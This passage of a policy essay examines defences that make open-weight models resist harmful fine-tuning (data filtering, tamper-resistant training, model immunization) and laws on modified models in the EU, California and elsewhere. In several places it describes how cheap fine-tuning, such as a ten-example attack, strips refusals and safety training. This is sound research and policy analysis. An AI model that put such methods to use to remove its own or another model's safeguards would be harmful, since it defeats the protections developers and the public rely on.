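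Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other groups removed toxic text from pretraining data and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns exact facts from a small set of documents, which a developer can leave out, but can become rude or willing to help with anything without seeing any particular document. If so, filtering can't replace refusals, and it doesn't stop an attacker from removing them.

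As well as filtering the training data, the researchers trained models on false biology that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from real papers. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at guessing on the test.

The most important counter-evidence comes from gpt-oss, a much larger model. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that filtering its training data had little effect. In OpenAI's worst-case test, the model still beat human experts on written questions about biological threats, so a developer can't assume that a filtered model will just make up its answers.

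Several explanations are possible. OpenAI may have filtered too little text, and outsiders can't check because developers' model cards often omit how much text they filtered and how. Size may also matter, since the larger gpt-oss model has 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless documents that a filter leaves in. A strong reasoning model might work out much of the missing material from ordinary biology.

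The models in *Deep Ignorance* can't settle this, because even the unfiltered one had little dangerous knowledge, answering only 43% of the harder questions correctly. A better test would pretrain two otherwise identical large models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then give both the same harmful training. The cost of two large pretraining runs probably explains why nobody outside the big companies has done this.

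### What defences cost legitimate modifiers

There is a lot of evidence, though mixed, on how defended models respond to harmful training, and much less on how they respond to legitimate training.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran one direct test of harmless training, fine-tuning their TAR models on economics texts. The biology version's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% and the chemistry version's from 58.6% to 62.8%, while the models' hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The researchers conclude that TAR can be compatible with harmless training.

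The test doesn't show that the defence left the model as easy to train. The researchers did not train an undefended model on the same texts, so nobody knows whether it would have gained more than five points, or gained five faster. They also used a learning rate ten times lower than in their standard attacks, and a hospital might well need a higher one. Economics is also an easy case because it is so far from biology. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing trainability on tasks that a model does badly until someone trains it, such as producing structured data from text. The discharge summaries would be a good candidate.

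A modifier whose data are close to the forbidden subject faces more risk. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that legitimate users must keep hazardous material out of their training data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. The hospital would find this advice hard to follow because its records mention influenza, antibiotic resistance and vaccine reactions, and it cannot know which notes are close enough to the hazardous set to cause the collapse that Dahlgren and Muhamed measured. TAR might tolerate all of these notes, but no one has tested this.

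*Deep Ignorance* tests whether safeguards survive harmless fine-tuning, but not how well the models learn anything new. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the filtered models stayed ignorant of hazardous biology, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtering result is good news for a modifier who worries about weakening a safeguard by accident. The developer trained the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way, so there is no obvious reason why a filtered model should learn discharge summaries more slowly, and in this respect filtering looks much better than TAR.

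Filtering makes a model less useful to people who work in the filtered field. The blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "microcephaly" and "memory b cells", and the strict filter removes any document with two such terms. When the researchers set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94% of the web text, about a ninth of what the strict filter removed. Most of the text removed by the strict filter was therefore probably harmless medicine and biology.

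The general tests might not reveal this loss. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of general knowledge because those subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the study doesn't measure what an infectious-disease ward would lose. A vaccine laboratory that wanted to restore the knowledge would need the same 10,000 training steps as an attacker. It could instead put papers in the prompt, which works with a filtered model unless the developer has added circuit breaking.

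A newer method tries to slow harmful training without affecting other training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) reshapes the model's error surface on harmful examples so that it curves sharply in some directions and barely curves in others. The condition number κ is the ratio between the sharpest and the gentlest curvature, and in standard theory training can be very slow when κ is large. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large κ is not enough, because the theory only gives an upper limit on how slow training can be. If the slope at the released weights is steep, an attacker still makes quick progress.

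Their method therefore also flattens the ground around the starting point. It takes one small step of length ρ in the direction an attacker would go, measures how much the harmful error falls, and trains the model to make that fall smaller. For a small step, the fall is roughly ρ times the steepness of the slope, so reducing it leaves the attacker on flatter ground. Nguyen and colleagues report that the defended models largely keep their general abilities and their capacity for harmless training, though they may therefore lose some of both. The method is too new for outsiders to have rerun its tests as they did for TAR. An attacker might also switch to a training method that works better where the error is hard to reduce, so Rosati and colleagues want inventors to attack their own defences with full knowledge of how they work.

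### Separating harmful skills from useful ones

All of these defences assume that a harmful capability is separate enough from useful ones to remove or block. This is partly true in biology. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is found in a fairly small specialist literature, and most people who modify models never need it. Losing it would affect some vaccine research and public health work, but a developer can decide to accept that, and the people affected are few and identifiable.

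Filtering is much harder for computer security. Someone who repairs a flaw first has to find it and understand how an attacker would use it. Z.AI used AI to list flaws in open-source projects, and an attacker with the same model would want the same list. Casper and colleagues say offensive hacking and defensive security are so closely intertwined that it remains an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would also have to remove much of ordinary programming, which is what companies like Anysphere want a model for.

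TAR's cybersecurity version lost less general knowledge than its biology version, 7.5 points against 12.6, but this doesn't show that the defense was selective in security. WMDP asks factual multiple-choice questions, and the general test covers subjects from law to astronomy, so neither involves finding or fixing a flaw in real code. To show selectivity, researchers would have to train a defended model to repair software and, separately, to attack it, and compare the results with those of an undefended model given the same training. In fraud, the harmful and legitimate skills are hardly separable, because writing a convincing false invoice takes the same skill as writing a real one.

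### Who decides what counts as harmful

Rosati and colleagues' framework lets the defender define harm, though they acknowledge that any definition is contentious and may protect some groups at the expense of others. O'Brien and colleagues also set aside the problem of defining harm and adopt WMDP as their target. The experts who wrote WMDP therefore chose the subject, a language model generated the blocklist, and the researchers picked the threshold. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but a developer that did the same with a released model would be making them for everyone who later modified it.

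A company that hosts a model can make exceptions for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could give them a database of sensitive biology to use with a filtered model, and withhold it from everyone else. Published weights are the same for everyone, so a defence built into them restricts a vaccine researcher as much as a terrorist.

Rosati and colleagues propose that future work could extend the approach to fields that are not harmful in themselves but carry high risk, such as health, law, finance and military uses. The hospital's own project might then be among those blocked. They also mention cryptographic methods that would stop anyone from changing the weights without authorisation. A developer with such a method could enforce its licence terms without going to court, including a ban on commercial use or on competing with the developer. Users would control only what the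 developer chose to allow.

The methods also work the same way whatever the developer's motive. Perplexity could undo much of R1's censorship because the model already knew the history. TAR would probably not have stopped Perplexity, since it did little to preserve refusals. But if a developer left every account of Tiananmen Square out of its pretraining data, modifiers would have to teach the model those events from the beginning.

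## Rules on modifying models, and the argument for restricting it

Unlike a defence built into the weights, a law can treat a hospital differently from someone who trains a model to write fraudulent invoices. But it can be enforced only against people and companies that a regulator can find. Few laws deal with further training directly. The most detailed official rules come from the European Union, and they mainly require paperwork.

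### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

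The Act doesn't say when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission (2025) dealt with this in guidelines published in July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing power. If C is the computing power that went into the original model and M is what the modifier used, the modifier counts as a provider when

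M > C / 3

Modifiers who don't know C and can't estimate it use a fixed number instead. The number is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the computing power for a training run grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. For the same model, a third of the computing power therefore means roughly a third of the text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider. Training on 50 million tokens, which might be enough for the hospital's summaries, would use a hundred-thousandth of that amount. The hospital may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which cover finished products such as a letter-writing program.

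A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the changes, and the copyright policy and data summary cover only the data the modifier added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the derivative does too, and the modifier also has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

The Commission warned in 2025 that it might change this approach as modifiers used more computing power. Its *General FAQ* still gives the one-third figure and says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". In later answers, summarised in CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office also considers how much operational control the modifier has over the resulting system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act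 means.

Composer 2 is probably one of the few derivatives above the threshold. If the base model accounted for about a quarter of its total computing power, as Robinson said, M is three times C, or nine times the threshold. Robinson's figure could be far off without changing the result, because M exceeds C / 3 whenever the base model accounts for less than three quarters of the total. Anysphere would then have to document its changes to Kimi K2.5. It did not mention Kimi at the launch in March 2026, and an independent developer found the connection in Cursor's API responses, according to Yuskeselieva's *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*.

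Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous modifications are far below the threshold, citing an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safety training. This is a fair criticism of the rule as a safety measure, but lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Any threshold low enough to cover a $0.20 modification would also cover the hospital, and the person making the $0.20 modification would probably ignore the rule.

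Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to recall a model. A recall could end official downloads but would not affect private copies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some were about safety and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

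### Which licences keep the open-source exemption

A developer that releases a model under a "free and open-source" licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, doesn't have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

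To qualify, the licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Developers may require people to credit them and to share derivatives on the same or comparable terms. Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the European Commission also accepts clauses that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the clauses are proportionate and don't single out particular groups of users.

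Under the Commission's list, a model loses the exemption if its licence allows only non-commercial or research use, bans distribution, imposes restrictions above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. MiniMax M2.7 doesn't qualify because of its non-commercial terms, Llama 4 because of its limit of 700 million monthly users, and Kimi K3 because large hosts need their own agreement. Devstral 2's revenue limit isn't on the list, but it almost certainly doesn't qualify either, because the Commission says anyone must be able to use the model. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences qualify. Kimi K2 is less clear, because its only unusual condition is that large companies must display the model's name, which is a form of credit but doesn't apply to everyone. It probably qualifies, since nobody needs a second licence.

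A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model. The Commission counts indirect charges, such as making the model free for academics but not for businesses, offering it only through the developer's own paid or ad-funded website, or requiring personal data in exchange for access. Developers can still sell optional support without losing the exemption.

This matters mostly for models below the frontier. The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk, whatever its licence, so the developer of a very capable open model has the same paperwork under Apache 2.0 as under terms that restrict modifiers.

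### California's vetoed bill, and Washington's proposals

California came close to making original developers responsible for modified versions of their models. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. If someone fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million, the result would have counted as a new model, and they would have had a developer's duties for it. Otherwise, it would have remained a derivative. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

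SB 1047 set its cutoff for modifications at 30% of its own threshold for large models, close to the third that the Commission later chose. The Commission implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but SB 1047 would have made this an explicit legal duty. A developer could hardly have met that duty by training a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests and then publishing the weights, since further training on ten examples can remove the refusals. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but after open-source developers objected, its sponsor limited this to copies under the developer's control.

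Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no rules on derivatives.

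In 2026 the argument in Washington has been about Chinese models. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Shepard and Eastland report what three officials said after Kimi K3 came out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot AI had improperly accessed American models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that do this. Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models. In November the House committees that had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere proposed restrictions on Chinese models.

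These measures concern where a model comes from, how its developer trained it, or what it can do. An American company could lose access to Kimi K3 under some of them and still be free to train an American open-weight model to do anything.

### Laws on what a derivative is for

Laws against particular kinds of modified model don't need a computing threshold. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament was still debating the bill at the start of 2026. Because the offence covers adapting a tool, it would apply to someone who trains an ordinary image model on such material, however short the training run. Making or possessing the images was already a crime in Britain, but the bill would let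 the police act against someone who had built the tool even if they found no images.

The EU has a similar ban in force under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent. Companies may not sell or supply a system meant for this, or one without reasonable measures to prevent it, and people may not use a system to create such images. A start-up that strips the safeguards from an image generator and offers the result as an app would break the requirement for reasonable measures, even if it never advertised nude pictures. It is less clear whether a bare adapter file trained on one woman's face counts as an AI "system", since it does nothing without the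 model it was trained for.

Since the same date, the EU has also required AI-generated content to be marked so that software can recognise it. Tse and colleagues note that people can run an open-weight model without any marking software, and that fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove a mark built into the model.

### Chinese guidance and the rules of model repositories

China's official guidance on derivative models is advisory. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends that developers of open models and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security, according to Tse and colleagues. Tencent and Moonshot AI have reacted more visibly to the proposed export ban on AI hacking tools than to this guidance.

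Repositories can act faster than legislators, though Hugging Face seems to have judged altered GLM-5.3 models more by how they were advertised than by what they could do. Removing a model from one site can also just move it to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that depict real people. Users then uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them. The move probably made the models harder for casual users to find, which is some benefit, but people who had wanted them enough to save copies still had them.

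### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 and reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models led to a public argument among AI companies. On 24 July 2026 a group of them published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter had 77 signatories three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Fireworks, Perplexity and DoorDash.

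The signatories say open weights let organisations keep control of their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies for misuse of distillation, since developers also use the technique legitimately.

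Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. His company was the most prominent AI developer that had not signed, and critics had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed stricter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

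Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open ones. But their disagreement about modification is narrower than the publicity suggested. Both accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and neither proposes a general ban.

### Four premises

Nobody in that exchange set out a complete argument for restricting further training, but the concerns on the restrictive side fit together as follows:

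1. Free modification lets anyone remove a model's safeguards.
2. This adds serious misuse.
3. Restrictions would bind the people who cause that misuse.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the user control lost.

If all four are true, governments should restrict the modification of capable open models. Rejecting any one of them breaks the argument.

### Premise 1: anyone can remove the safeguards

Almost everyone accepts that it is hard to control how people modify and use open-weight models. The letter's signatories concede that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei says guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights. Casper and colleagues write that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily and use them without oversight. But they respond with a list of sixteen open research problems and do not call for a ban.

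Gomes objects that closed models can have this weakness too. The ten-example attack worked on both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was modified through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If customers can fine-tune a closed model, they may be able to remove its refusals, and a ban on publishing weights would not prevent that.

Gomes is right about the attack but understates what a host can do about it. After OpenAI's checks missed the harmful examples in 2023, the company could improve those checks for every later customer. A host can also read the training data, test the derivative before anyone uses it, and close the account. A developer that has published its weights can't fix the copies people already have. An altered hosted model is also available only to people the account holder lets in, whereas thousands of strangers can use one person's altered copy of an open model. Gomes therefore gives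 a good reason to regulate hosts, but open models are more exposed to this kind of misuse than hosted ones.

The premise holds even for models as large as GLM-5.3, because people who can't train one can download an altered copy. Better tamper resistance could eventually make the premise false.

### Premise 2: this adds serious misuse

The letter's signatories reply that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find flaws, simulate attacks and respond to them. They think openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, because it lets many people examine a model. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

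Opponents of restrictions have a good example in Hugging Face's response to the July attack, which OpenAI's agents had carried out. The company turned to an open model, GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Nothing suggests that Hugging Face had to retrain it first, so the case is better evidence for publishing capable models than for letting people remove their safeguards. A closed provider could also have solved the problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals.

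Amodei replies that broad access may well help attackers more than defenders, for example in biology. Anthropic's post describes a future in which capable models help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. He thinks tests before release should determine who benefits more.

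The defence argument comes from software, where one programmer can write a fix and send it to every machine within days. It holds up fairly well for hacking but not for a pandemic, and it doesn't apply at all to abusive images, which do harm as soon as someone makes them. Waiting for "demonstrated" harm is sensible where harms are frequent and small enough to learn from, but for a rare catastrophe it means not acting until the first one has happened.

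The premise is therefore true for abusive images and uncertain but serious for biology. It is weaker for hacking, since many open models will attempt attacks without further training.

### Premise 3: restrictions would bind those who cause the misuse

The argument for restriction is weakest when applied to the ban Washington was discussing in July, which would stop American companies from using Chinese models. Amodei himself rejects that ban, writing that it would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The House committees were mainly worried about American dependence on Chinese AI and the possibility that the models write insecure code. Restricting DoorDash makes sense if its dependence is the problem, but it has no effect on a ransomware gang.

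Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions can make things worse by moving people to places where nobody can watch them. Gomes compares three policies:

- If governments restrict access and offer no alternative, users turn to informal channels, foreign providers and illegal supply chains.
- If they restrict access but also provide monitored, subsidised computing, more users stay where auditors can see them, though determined evaders still leave.
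- If they allow open weights and put the controls in the chips, models can spread widely while the hardware records what people do with them.

As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that their employees were using public AI tools the organisation had prohibited. Both show that people evade controls on AI, but the first concerns chips and the second hosted chatbots, not model weights. The movement of models from Civitai to Hugging Face is better evidence that users find another source, although Hugging Face is also public and also takes models down.

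Gomes proposes chips that would log training runs and cap the computing power of unapproved workloads. This remedy has a similar problem to the EU threshold. Removing refusals takes so little computing power that any cap high enough for the hospital to train its model would probably also allow refusals to be removed. The chips would do more against a group trying to add new abilities. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without such controls would remain in use.

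The best reply to all these objections is to aim the restriction at developers. Only a few dozen organisations at most can pretrain a model as capable as GLM-5.3, and they have offices, staff and customers. If one of them doesn't publish its weights, no modifier can strip the safeguards from them, whether or not that modifier obeys the law. This works only for future models, and only if the law covers the developers that would otherwise publish. The most capable open models currently come from China, so an American law on its own would miss them. Amodei accepts this and writes that testing would need to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks that may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too.

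Some signs suggest he could be right. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their new models' hacking abilities. But the companies chose to do this, in one case under the threat of a law, and none committed to keeping a model private if it failed a test. For now, the premise is false for rules that forbid people to modify models. It could become true for rules on developers if China and the United States both adopted them.

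### Premise 4: the harm avoided outweighs the control lost

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on premise 3. Let q be the yearly chance of a disaster that free modification adds, b the share of that chance that a restriction removes, and H the size of the disaster. Then

harm avoided per year = q × b × H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is one in a thousand and H is a million deaths. A restriction that worked in every important country might remove half the added chance (b = 0.5) and save 500 lives a year on average. A restriction that only law-abiding companies in one country followed might have b = 0.02 and save 20. The burden on legitimate users in that country would be the same in both cases, because they would comply with either restriction.

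That loss is more than an inconvenience. The hospital can't send its records out, and no commercial host had much reason to teach a model Basque. Gomes adds that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have data centres with the kind of chip AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation can download a small open model and adapt it on ordinary servers, or send its data abroad. The letter's signatories also worry that a few closed providers would become "single points of failure" whose faults outsiders cannot detect.

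Supporters of restriction can answer many of these objections by applying it only to the most capable models. Amodei favours exempting less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. The hospital, Latxa and Airbnb's assistant would then be unaffected. Anysphere might still be affected, because it needs a model near the frontier at programming, and programming skill is hard to separate from hacking.

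Anyone writing a narrow limit also has to decide whether the threshold for "most capable" stays fixed or rises as the technology improves. If it stays fixed, ordinary models will cross it in time, and the hospital's next model might be among them. If it rises, it will eventually exempt models that can do everything today's most dangerous ones can. Defenders may have caught up on hacking by then, but they may not have on biology, so a fixed threshold makes more sense for tests of biological knowledge than for tests of programming.

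Supporters can also point out that a government can lift a restriction, but nobody can recall published weights. This favours caution with the small number of models whose risks testers can't yet judge. It is a weaker argument for a general rule, because restrictions also do lasting damage. A company that has moved its developers abroad or built its product around a closed model may not reverse that decision after the government lifts the restriction.

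### Four instruments

The same premises give different answers for different kinds of restriction.

| Instrument | Can outsiders still remove safeguards? | Misuse it could reduce | Whom it binds | What legitimate users lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No release | Not from the weights, unless someone steals them | Most kinds, for new models only | Developers, where the law applies | Their own copy and any training of it |
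| Staged release | Yes, after the delay | Mainly hacking, if defenders use the time | Developers, where the law applies | Weeks or months of access |
| Hosted fine-tuning only | Sometimes, but the host can detect and stop it | Most kinds, if the host checks well | Developers and hosts | Local copies, and any training the host refuses |
| Liability for modifiers | Yes | Careless harm by businesses | Modifiers with assets and an address | Money for testing and insurance |

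Keeping the weights private is the only restriction that prevents open modification altogether, and it restricts users the most. It doesn't make a model safe, since people can still misuse or break into closed models, as the letter's signatories point out. It also doesn't work for long if only one developer does it, because open models trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability, and a rival might soon publish something similar. A developer that finds its model could give real help with a biological weapon should still keep it private, because several months without a public copy are worth having and the developer can't regain that time after releasing the weights.

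Staged release delays modification of a model without trying to prevent it permanently, so users still get control in the end. The developer publishes the weights only after vetted partners and hosted customers have used the model, as with GLM-5.3. This works well for hacking risks, because defenders can use the delay to fix flaws that the model finds. It works badly for biological risks, because a delay of weeks doesn't help if a vaccine takes a year or more.

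The developer also has to be willing to stop. If it releases the weights on schedule whatever the testers find, the stages only postpone the problem. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers should act at lower ability levels than closed developers do, because they can't rely on monitoring or access limits after release. They also admit that nobody has yet agreed on thresholds specific to open weights. Mandatory tests like those Amodei wants would supply a stopping point, provided the testers first remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

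Hosted fine-tuning without downloads would let most companies adapt a model while the host checks the results and can still withdraw them, as Thinking Machines could with Inkling 2 Small. The European Commission says in its guidelines that whoever controls the weights may count as the modifier when a customer trains through an API, so the host could take on duties that would have fallen to the customer if they had downloaded the model.

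The main objection to hosted training is that the host decides what training to allow. Perplexity could remove Chinese censorship from R1 because it had the weights. DeepSeek, which operates under Chinese law, would have had good reason to refuse that training on its own servers. The hospital couldn't use a hosted service. Hosting therefore works as a stage before release or for a few very dangerous models, but making it the general rule would take away most of what makes open weights useful.

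Liability rules leave people free to modify models but make some of them pay for the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Gomes expects this to make companies that deploy modified models liable for defects. If the hospital's derivative reports the wrong dose and a patient is injured, the hospital may have to show that its modified model was not at fault. This gives the hospital a good reason to test the derivative properly. Unlike the AI Act's threshold, the rule doesn't depend on computing power.

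SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for lightly fine-tuned versions of its model. Developers know the model best and can more easily afford the liability, but they don't see the data that a modifier, such as a hospital, trains on. A developer facing claims over thousands of modified versions it doesn't know about would probably stop publishing weights. Making the modifier liable avoids these problems, but it doesn't deter criminals, who don't expect to be sued, and Gomes concedes that it doesn't address non-commercial misuse.

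The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. Many of the Hugging Face models without refusals probably qualify, since hobbyists make them and give them away. Without the exemption, a court could order some of these uploaders to pay compensation if a victim could identify them and link the injury to their model. Removing the exemption would also expose a university group that publishes a free Basque model to such claims.
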